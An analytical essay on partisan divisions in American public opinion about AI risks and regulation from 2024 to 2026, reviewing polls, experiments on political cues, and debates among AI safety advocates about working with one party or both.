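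The institute did attach objections to most of its policy questions. In one, voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity. The standards would have to include safeguards against AI helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the standards. Voters overall also preferred standards to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%.

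Yet the parties were 22 points apart in the Annenberg survey on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both questions are about regulation, but answering Annenberg's also means judging a government led by Donald Trump. A Republican may want strict rules but be reluctant to say that Trump's government has failed to provide them. In the same survey, 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats thought the amount of regulation was about right.

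Something similar may have happened in Georgia. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves. In June, the AI Policy Institute had offered a national sample a similar choice between government-led and company-led standards, and 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans chose government. Republican support was the same in both polls, so the gap was wider in Georgia because more Democrats favoured government regulation. The Georgia poll ran from 7 to 15 October, shortly after Trump and the companies agreed on self-policing, which may have made company-led rules less attractive to Democrats. The two polls also differed in method and geography.

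The gap between the parties on whether the government is doing enough has been fairly steady. Annenberg found a gap of 24 points in February and March and 22 in the summer, and the ABC poll, with slightly different wording, found 26 in October. More than half of Republicans wanted more regulation in each poll. October seems to be the latest month for which anyone has published views on AI risk by party, so there are no comparable figures from after the midterm elections.

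### Polls by organisations that take sides

The AI Policy Institute is an advocate as well as a pollster. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes it as a non-profit that wants "a more cautious path" in AI development. The institute also commissioned the 2023 survey on the threat to human existence, which YouGov carried out. The Institute for Family Studies, as noted earlier, has also taken a side on AI policy. The other pollsters named here are universities, research centres, news organisations and commercial firms that were not campaigning for a particular AI law.

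In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks, and the gap between the parties was 9 points. Pew found a 7-point gap that month with a similar question and a randomly recruited sample. So the institute's respondents do not seem especially united, and its small gaps on safeguards probably reflect its choice of questions.

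Its interpretation is more one-sided. The report puts its party comparisons under the heading "Partisan differences are negligible" and calls the 11-point gap on export controls the widest in the study. But another of its questions produced a 14-point gap. Given a choice between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre at all, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans chose no data centre.

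### Pace and competition with China

Most Republicans and most Democrats in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast, though the share of Republicans, 54%, was 22 points lower. Only 8% of all adults thought development was too slow.

Competition with other countries divides the parties more clearly. In Pew's June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Republicans in the AP-NORC survey were also more likely to want the government to give high priority to competing with countries like China and to growing the economy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that Democrats were more likely to give high priority to limiting environmental harm.

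Neither result shows what people would give up to stay ahead. When pollsters ask about that trade-off, the wording of the cautious option strongly affects the answers. In June 2024, 75% of respondents in each party told the AI Policy Institute they preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be first. But the institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter worried about China could choose it without agreeing to let the country fall behind.

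Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach that managed potential risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Democrats were more likely to choose it than Republicans, though majorities of both did.

As Scanlon describes it, Politico's May 2026 poll asked people to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China then develops it faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement split 42% to 42%. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first. Politico's September poll also found the public split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, and Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

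A party average can hide this division among Trump voters. In the May poll, only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted strict regulation or broad principles set by the government. Trump voters split 42% to 42% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

Concern about foreign rivals can also make Republicans favour more restrictions. In 2024, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. In 2026, the figures for export controls were 72% and 61%. The gap barely changed, from 14 points to 11, even though the parties switched order on general concern.

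Testing AI models before release is another example. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing. Support for government testing for national security was 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The questions differed in other ways too, so the national security framing may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, which party supports regulation more seems to depend on whether people think a rule protects the public from companies or the country from its enemies.

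The original pattern therefore needs some changes. Party gaps were small on human control and on safeguards with no stated cost, but large on economic inequality and on most questions where people judged the current government. Republicans wanted both a faster race with China and tighter export controls. The clearest evidence that the parties now disagree about how severe the risk is comes from the YouGov and ABC polls of September and October 2026.

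### Which party, government or company people trust

The public does not necessarily trust the party whose supporters worry more about AI to handle the issue. Pollsters ask which party people trust on AI in several ways, and the results differ depending on the question.

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. The difference was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (Fox News, 2026) reports a small Democratic lead on a similar question.

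| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March 2026 | 19% | 20% | Neither 33%, both about the same 24% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | None |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | None |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 23% | 21% | Neither 39%, both equally nearly 20% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 26% | 19% | Neither 49% |

"Neither" was the most popular answer in surveys that offered it. In the AP-NORC survey, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. The Democrats' 7-point lead in October is the clearest advantage for either party. The same pollsters had found the parties about level in April.

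Republicans are also less sure of Trump's record on AI than of his presidency as a whole. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure. Four per cent of Democrats approved of each, so the partisan gap was −73 points on his presidency and −36 on his AI policy. In the ABC poll in October, 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

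Trust in government regulators seems to depend on who runs the government. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats are thus more likely both to want more regulation and to doubt that the present government would do it well.

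Views of AI companies have started to divide by party too. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that the differences also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic was an exception. Its scores differed by 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. These differences are in reputation scores, not percentages of people, so they can't be compared with the gaps in the polls above. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans also expected AI to harm their careers and pay.

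### Compared with climate change and immigration

Trump has compared AI fears to climate change, but opinion on AI is so far less divided by party than opinion on climate change was a decade ago. Before Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical, 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed in human-caused climate change. That 38-point gap is larger than any in the 2026 polls on AI risks or regulation, although the climate figures cover only Catholics and come from a question about fact.

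Most Catholic Democrats and most Catholic Republicans were on opposite sides of the climate question, which may matter more than the size of the gap between them. On AI, majorities of both parties are usually on the same side. Most Republicans think AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it. One exception is that 63% of Democrats but 47% of Republicans believe AI is bad for society.

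In these polls, the parties were further apart on data centres than on any risk from AI itself. In the Georgia poll, 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed more data centres, a 32-point gap. Opponents' main reasons were the environment, the effect on people living nearby, and water and electricity use. These are issues the parties often disagree about, and none requires a view on whether AI could escape human control.

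For immigration, the available comparison is of how firmly the public associates an issue with one party. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that more adults agreed with Republicans than with Democrats on immigration policy, by 5 points, and more agreed with Democrats on environmental policy, by 14. On AI policy, 51% agreed with neither party. A party's lead is a poor measure of how far apart the two parties' supporters are, because they could disagree completely on immigration and leave neither party with a lead.

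### Left and right in other countries

The best evidence from outside the United States suggests that left and right do not generally divide over AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents first rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in all seven countries, and political ideology did not predict it.

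They then ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. People on the left and right had similar preferences.

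Perceived risk mattered much more than party. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly.

This result is a limited guide to party divisions. That AI "requires regulation" is another statement that is easy to agree with. Lundgren and Tallberg also controlled for how risky people thought AI was when they tested whether ideology predicted support for regulation. If people on the left supported regulation because they saw more risk, the test would have attributed that support to risk perception and found no effect of ideology.

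The comparison of left and right also combined all seven countries, so the average could hide a division in one of them. "Left" and "right" mean different things in China and Brazil, and an American can identify with a party without having a strong ideology. The survey took place when American polls showed little partisan gap on general concern about AI. It is unclear whether other countries have since divided as the United States has.

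## Whether leaders' cues caused the party gap on AI

In 2024, general concern about AI was 9 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but by 2026 it was 7 points higher among Democrats. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), this 16-point shift came from a 10-point rise among Democrats and a 6-point fall among Republicans. Both changes could be responses to Donald Trump's enthusiasm for AI, with Republicans following him and Democrats moving away from him. But Democrats may instead have followed Democratic leaders, and people in either party may have reacted to news that had little to do with politicians.

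### When the gap changed

Trump's posts calling AI fears a hoax cannot have caused this change, because he wrote them in September, after Pew's June 2026 interviews. Earlier cues are better candidates. By June 2025, when the gap had already moved 10 of the 16 points, Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order, and Vice-President Vance and David Sacks had both spoken dismissively of AI safety. The gap moved another 6 points over the following year, nearly all because Democrats' views changed.

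A daily survey suggests that the parties began to switch positions on AI even earlier. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". From December 2024 onwards, Republicans' average support was higher than Democrats'. That was a month after Trump won the election and a month before he took office, so his actions as president can't have started the change. But the Republican platform had attacked Biden's order in July 2024, so people already had cues to follow.

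Jones recruits about 330 people a month from an online panel that does not perfectly represent the country, so the exact month in which one party overtook the other is uncertain. The cause may also have come well before that month. The survey question measures support for AI development, and people can support development while worrying about its risks.

On jobs, by contrast, Republicans were almost as likely to expect losses in 2026 as in 2024, and the share who expected more jobs rose only from 4% to 7%. If Republicans took their whole view of AI from Trump, who promises that it will bring great wealth, their fears about jobs should have eased more.

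We also can't easily tell how much each party responded to cues, because nobody knows how concern would have changed without them. Between 2021 and 2023, before the parties' leaders had taken clearly opposing sides, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties. A smaller rise in both parties could have happened after 2024 without cues. The table shows how much of the change in each party cues would have to explain if other news had changed concern equally in both.

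| Change that other news would have caused in both parties | Left for cues to explain among Democrats | Left for cues to explain among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | +16 | 0 |
| 0 | +10 | −6 |
| +5 | +5 | −11 |
| +10 | 0 | −16 |

All four rows fit Pew's figures, including the first, in which Republicans did not respond to cues at all, and the last, in which Democrats did not. So the 16-point change is not evidence of backlash in particular, even if leaders caused it.

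Some people may also have changed party instead of changing their minds about AI. Suppose 55 of 100 Republicans are mainly concerned about AI. If 10 of the 100 leave the party, and 9 of those 10 are concerned, then 46 of the remaining 90 are concerned, or 51%. Concern among Republicans has fallen by 4 points, though no one has changed their mind. Such a lopsided departure is unlikely, but a smaller shift of this kind could account for part of the change.

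Leaders' cues could explain a change this large. In the October 2020 experiment, Trump's endorsement of a vaccine opened a gap of about 37 points between the parties. But cues in real news articles have had much smaller effects that fade, so leaders would probably have had to repeat their cues for months.

### Before and after the "hoax" posts

No published poll series or panel appears to compare the parties on the same question just before and just after Trump's September posts. Polls from the following weeks found large gaps, such as a 24-point difference in a YouGov poll between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who said AI's risks were very serious. Without a matching figure from August, nobody can say how much of that gap was new.

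Politico's poll comes closest to a baseline, although Trump began speaking about the subject while it was under way. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September. Scanlon gives the results by how people voted in 2024:

| Risk of AI destroying humanity | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 26% | 17% |
| Moderate | 29% | 27% |

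The first two rows add up to 43% of the left and 34% of the right, a gap of 9 points. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll a month later, the gap on a high risk of human extinction was 16 points. The 7-point difference may not be due to Trump, because the pollsters used different questions and answers, and one grouped people by vote and the other by party. It could also be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 7 points if each poll had about 700 people on each side.

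Jones plans to keep his daily survey running until at least June 2027 and publishes the individual answers, so other researchers could use it to look for a change in September, though they could detect only a large one. If a third of each month's respondents are Republicans, a change of less than about 0.4 in their average support on the seven-point scale could easily be due to chance. The average for all respondents fell by only about 0.5 over the first two years of the survey.

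A backlash was certainly possible. The Los Angeles Times reported that 67% of adults in the late September AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. But many of them may have disapproved before he wrote the posts, and people can disapprove of a president's record on AI without becoming more worried about AI because of what he said.

### Experiments on AI itself

Experiments avoid these timing problems, and researchers have run several on AI. The largest, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, and a comparison group read no statement.

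The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they took in far more of it than most people do from a speech on the news.

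In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the results, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses in their arguments | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
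| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The statements tended to bring people's views closer together. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements also increased the share who chose the balanced one.

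Battiston and colleagues conclude that "politicizing AI" reduces both mobilisation and polarisation. This goes beyond their evidence. The pessimistic statement did not reduce willingness to sign, and polarisation here means the choice between optimistic and pessimistic petitions, not the distance between parties. Most importantly, participants did not learn which party the politician belonged to, so the experiment did not test the effect of a party cue.

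The study is still useful evidence about how people respond when no party leader's name is attached. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology, so people on the left and right seem to have responded to the arguments in much the same way. If the same statements divided them once a leader's name was added, the name would be the likely cause. However, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected which policies they wanted.

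In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative message about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. A comparison group read no message. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher numbers mean a better effect on the environment, the positive message raised the average rating by about 20 points with either source. The negative message lowered it by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist.

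The source clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people preferred a refrigerator with AI to an ordinary one. Sources may still matter for AI. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so people in both groups had reason to think that science supported the message. Neither source belonged to a party, so hearing a claim from a journalist instead of a scientist would not tell a Republican that it came from the other side.

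In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when an AI system itself seems to belong to the other political side. In December 2025 and January 2026, they had ChatGPT try to change the minds of 2,144 Americans over three rounds of discussion. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves.

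Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the opposing party. The strongest version also discussed the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever was from the opposing party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale of 0 to 4 among participants who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest one, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

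The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive but did not cause a backlash, since people still moved towards its position. They also wrote and argued more, which suggests that the warning made them defend their view instead of ignoring the conversation. The topics were economic, so the experiment does not show how people respond to claims about AI's dangers. But the strongest warning also lowered trust in AI chatbots in general by 0.10 standard deviations. Linking one AI company to the other party therefore had a small effect on people's opinion of the technology, at least on whether it gives reliable information.

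*Ad Machina*, an experiment from the summer of 2024, asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump first appointed the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, and Biden later reappointed him, so the survey could truthfully name either president, though it presented neither as taking a position on AI. People were more willing to hand the decision to AI when they read that the other party's president had appointed Powell than when they read that their own party's president had. This is evidence that dislike of the people in charge can make AI more attractive. But the experiment compared only the two presidents, so it cannot show whether the out-party president raised support for AI or the in-party president lowered it.

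No published experiment appears to attribute a position on AI safety to a named party leader. The central claim, that a leader's assurance about AI makes the other party's supporters more worried, is therefore untested, as is the reverse claim that a Democrat's warning would make Republicans less worried. Evidence on vaccines and other policies makes both claims plausible, but it is not about AI, and some of it shows no backlash.

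### Other explanations for the change

Several differences between Democrats and Republicans could produce a gap on AI even without cues from leaders. But most of them existed before 2024, and a difference that stayed the same cannot by itself explain why the parties switched positions.

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found in a series of experiments that more conservative Americans were less comfortable with AI and trusted it less. In the first study, 400 people rated AI that diagnoses diseases and AI that drives cars. More socially conservative people saw both as riskier, which accounted for their lower comfort. The link with conservatism held only for tasks where failure would have serious consequences.

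Castelo and Ward attribute this to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threat and uncertainty, which is unlikely to have disappeared in five years. Yet since 2023 conservative Republicans have become less concerned about AI in daily life, and liberal Democrats more concerned. The relationship was weak even in 2021. Social conservatism alone explained 4% or less of the differences in comfort, so other influences could easily have outweighed it. Conservatives may also still be wary of driverless cars while feeling better about AI as an industry.

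The change of president best fits the timing of the party gap. Jones suggests that people see more to gain from a powerful technology when their own party holds power, which would explain why Republican support overtook Democratic support soon after the election. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that Republicans had also become more likely than Democrats to trust the government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat could conclude that AI had become more dangerous because Trump now oversaw it, without knowing anything he had said about it.

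This explanation is hard to separate from the cue explanation, because winning an election also gives a leader more attention. Some evidence suggests that people did not see a sharp difference between the parties on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various policies better than Trump, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said she would have done about the same on AI regulation. Overall, more people gave that answer about AI than about any other policy in the survey. This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because most people gave a different answer.

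ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports a survey in which 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The article's suggested explanation is that the parties' supporters work in different industries, but that was also true in 2024, when Republicans were more likely to expect job losses.

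Toscano and Stone (2026) found in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that college-educated voters were much less worried than others about losing their jobs to AI within two years. This weakens the case that occupation explains some of the change because AI has started to threaten different jobs. Earlier warnings often featured truck drivers and factory workers, while newer systems write and program. If that shift explained the change, people with degrees, who now lean Democratic, should be especially anxious.

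Young adults lean Democratic, and Pew Research Center (2026) reports that their concern about AI has continued to climb. Axios thinks their fears about entry-level jobs partly explain the party divide, but age probably doesn't account for much of it. If, for example, 20% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans were under 30, and concern rose by 15 points more among the young than among everyone else, the age difference would widen the gap by 0.08 × 15, or about 1 point. Young people's growing concern also can't explain why concern fell among Republicans.

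**Data centres and the environment.** Environmental news may have worried Democrats more, since they generally care more about the environment. In Jones's survey, the odds that people mentioned water or electricity when explaining their answers rose more than sixfold each year. Such worries can affect how people see AI in general. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the negative environmental message also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points on the 200-point scale. A Democrat who reads about a data centre's electricity use could therefore become more worried about AI without a cue from any politician. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the change since 2024 this explains, and it does not account for the fall in worry among Republicans.

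**China.** Republicans put a higher priority than Democrats on leading the world in AI, and this could make them play down its risks. The headline of Goddard's report on the Politico poll says fears of China "drive" polarisation, but a single poll cannot show causation.

The figures by vote suggest a smaller role for China. On the left, 72% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 61% on the right, an 11-point gap. Pausing development was favoured by 58% on the left and 44% on the right, a 14-point gap. If competition with China were the main reason for disagreement over a pause, the gap on pausing should be much larger than the gap on risk.

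Party gaps on export controls also barely moved between 2024 and 2026, while the parties switched places on general concern about AI. A sudden rise in Republican hostility to China is therefore unlikely to have caused the switch. AI may still have become more closely associated with competition with China, but Trump has helped to make that connection by arguing that a slowdown would give China an advantage. If Republicans learned that argument from him, it is part of the cue explanation rather than an alternative to it.

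**Views on regulation.** People may be fitting AI into what they already think about business and government. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who thought AI would replace workers and harm consumers favoured restrictions, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt, such as through retraining. These beliefs matched people's existing political preferences.

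Dislike of regulation could explain a change in views, because the debate has changed. In 2021 it was mainly about an unfamiliar technology, and by 2026 it was also about how far to regulate some very large companies. A Republican who dislikes regulation might then play down the risks to avoid it. Dolan adds that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether they did so or reached the same view on their own.

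Voters may also have influenced leaders. When Toscano and Stone asked how a candidate's position would affect people's votes, Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Politicians who know this have a reason to support such laws, and may appear to be leading opinion when they are following it. Pressure from voters cannot explain Trump's position, though, since he has been less cautious about AI than many of his voters.

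The case that leaders' cues changed opinion is strongest for Republicans. Their general concern about AI fell even though the news gave them little reason to worry less, and jobs, age and the environment would all have increased their concern. The most plausible reasons for the fall are a party leader's enthusiasm and a friendly government. Democrats' rising concern has too many possible causes to tell whether backlash against Trump contributed.

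### A study that could settle it

An experiment could test the cue explanation directly by attributing statements about AI risk to real leaders. The statements should include both reassurance and calls for caution, because people may react differently when a leader says something unexpected. Trump and Governor Gavin Newsom of California would be good choices because each has called for caution on AI and resisted it at different times.

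Researchers could write one reassuring and one cautious message that fit both men's records, and randomly assign respondents to seven groups:

- three groups would read the reassuring message, attributed to Trump, to Newsom or to nobody;
- three would read the cautious message, attributed in the same three ways;
- one would read nothing.

As in Nicholson's experiments, the groups with no named leader would let researchers separate backlash from in-party following. The last group would show the effect of the message itself, and whether people move away from a leader's position or are only less persuaded, as they were by ChatGPT.

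The researchers should ask participants about their party before showing any message, and ask separately about job losses, misuse, loss of control and support for particular laws. They should also ask which positions participants already associate with each leader, since many Republicans will know Trump's beforehand.

The study would need about 22,000 people, or nearly 1,600 from each party in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect on an opinion that divides people about equally. That is expensive but feasible, since the vaccine experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues had almost four times as many participants. The effects that Battiston and colleagues found did not last. Interviewing the same people again after a few days and after a few months would show whether the effects in this study do.

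Even a perfect experiment would show only what effect cues can have. To measure the effect they had between 2024 and 2026, researchers need people whose views they recorded before the leaders spoke. Battiston and colleagues may already have such a record. They interviewed their participants just before the 2024 election and questioned some of them again in December and January. They had also asked which party people felt close to. They used the second survey to check whether the statements had a lasting effect, but the American answers could also show whether Democrats and Republicans moved apart after Trump won. With perhaps a thousand Americans, that comparison would detect only a large change.

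The next opportunity to test this comes in January 2027, when a new Congress meets and party leaders will have to choose which AI bills to put forward. A panel that interviewed people in December and again in the spring could compare those who had heard about the leaders' positions with those who had not. It would have the same weakness as the study of Pope Francis's encyclical, because people who follow the news differ from people who don't. But it could show whether individuals changed their minds about AI, and whether they did so before or after learning where their party stood.

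## What AI safety advocates have argued about messengers and parties

AI safety advocates have argued for years about whether to seek allies in one party, both or neither. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone.

### The Glenn Beck question

In 2023 a LessWrong user suggested that Yudkowsky give an interview to Glenn Beck, a well-known conservative broadcaster. According to *I think Eliezer should go on Glenn Beck*, no other popular news host took the danger from AI seriously. Beck had made two hour-long programmes about AI in a month, and said that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had turned down interviews for political reasons.

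Supporters of going on conservative programmes hoped to reach retired people who vote and write to Congress. Some also thought that going only on neutral programmes was likely to polarise the issue.

Opponents feared that the interview would make AI safety look like a Republican cause and put off progressives, who they said dominated most American institutions. One argued that no cause can keep the support of both parties, and that AI safety needs the left because it needs the government to act. Other commenters replied that most people in both parties distrusted China and supported arming Ukraine. Another joked that someone should go on a conservative show to praise the chips that run AI, so that liberals would want to ban them.

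The opponents worried about the wrong partisan label, since by 2026 Democrats were the more worried party and a Republican president was calling AI fears a hoax. In July 2025, a commenter who had predicted harm was asked whether they still expected it, and replied that they didn't, that they had since done the same thing themselves, and that they had probably been wrong. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Beck's audience that companies were building AI they did not know how to control, according to Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025). Nobody seems to have measured whether such interviews make Beck's listeners more worried about AI, or whether they put off anyone else.

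### The case against a party label

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a party that opposes AI safety can block them even from the minority. It can also undo executive orders once it wins the presidency, as happened to Biden's order on AI after less than 15 months.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay posted before the 2026 midterms, argues that campaigners can get themselves associated with a party. It gives the example of an astronomer who thinks an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, but who posts constantly about zoning reform between television appearances. People would wonder how real the asteroid was, and start to see it as one more political cause. AI safety campaigners can't avoid politics, because they ask governments for rules and treaties, but the essay recommends that the movement's public figures keep their opinions on other issues to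 themselves. It also recommends that safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

The essay's main example is climate change, which became partisan despite its universal appeal. Industries that stood to lose money funded efforts to present it as a left-wing cause, the proposed remedies resembled what the left already wanted, and activists took up other causes too. Campaigners control only their own behaviour, so however disciplined they are, AI companies can still pay for a similar campaign, and rules for large companies will still sound left-wing to many people.

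Bonomi's trade experiment supports the advice to keep quiet. Revealing a view on abortion lowered the speaker's support by 13 points among people who disagreed and raised it by about 2 among people who agreed. With an audience split evenly on abortion, the average loss would be (13 − 2) / 2, or 5.5 points. An opinion on zoning would presumably lose the speaker less support. The essay's distinction between AI policy and other politics also matches the evidence that scientists lose less trust by supporting a policy than by supporting a candidate.

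Others have suggested ways to keep the debate technical. AI companies could report incidents to a confidential database like the one for aviation safety, and experts could agree on how to describe the problem before the parties do. The usual model is the effort to protect the ozone layer, where industry helped design the solution and the evidence of damage was clear, although AI has no single measurement as clear as the ozone hole.

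### The case for working through one party

Much major legislation has passed through one party's efforts. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, passed without any Republican votes. Supporters of this approach argue that a party that adopts a cause brings money, activists and officials who can act without new laws. People find it easier to agree with an idea that nobody opposes, but also easier to ignore it. The risk of relying on one party is that the other may later undo its work. Three years after the act passed, Republicans ended or cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits.

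Some replies to the "second cause" essay made a more specific argument for the left. One commenter said that the left already wanted to restrict AI, and that safety advocates who kept their distance from the left had gone to work for AI companies and helped them race. The response was that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, not a powerful technology, and that politicians such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis show that some Republicans are open to persuasion.

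Support from both parties doesn't guarantee a law. In June 2026 Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte presented a draft bill that would have applied rules like those in the strongest state laws on advanced AI nationwide. In exchange, it would have stopped states from passing many laws of their own. Leading safety groups rejected it, and one ran adverts against Trahan, according to Anton Leicht's July 2026 essay *The Flood*. Leicht argues that the groups couldn't accept a compromise because they had built such a broad alliance against the earlier ban on state laws, including unions, child safety groups and populists. They also expected a better deal later, as more voters came to care about AI.

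From January, Democrats can hold hearings and write bills without Republican help, but to pass them they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The case for working through one party is therefore stronger for getting AI onto the agenda than for passing a law in the next two years.

### Did working with Biden create Republican opposition?

Advocates disagree about whether working with the Biden administration made AI safety look like a Democratic cause. On one view, they took technical proposals to the people in power, Biden adopted some of them in his 2023 executive order, and that was enough to turn Republicans against a fairly neutral cause. Some critics say advocates should have insisted on bills with sponsors from both parties and had them ready for a crisis. Defenders of the order reply that Congress was unlikely to act soon and that time seemed short.

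The other view is that Republicans were rejecting Biden and regulation in general, and that their opposition to AI safety was weak. One advocate who talked to Republican congressional staff in 2025 found that they were waiting to learn Trump's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks.

Later events support parts of both views. The order gave Republicans something to campaign against, as their 2024 platform showed. But two years later senior Republicans were negotiating over powers to block dangerous models, which suggests their opposition was not fixed. Among the public, Republicans' general concern about AI fell by only 4 points between Pew's 2023 survey, before the order, and its 2024 survey, after it, though the question was not about regulation. Nobody can know whether Republicans would have opposed AI safety anyway once Trump had taken up the industry's cause.

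### A popular movement or separate messengers

In September 2025 Leicht published a post called *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks AI safety's main strengths are its credible experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also thinks the movement could drop extinction from its demands in favour of issues that draw bigger crowds. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out these objections alongside the case for a movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that organised groups of voters will shape what it does. On this view, protests about jobs, children and data centres would give safety advocates allies they lack.

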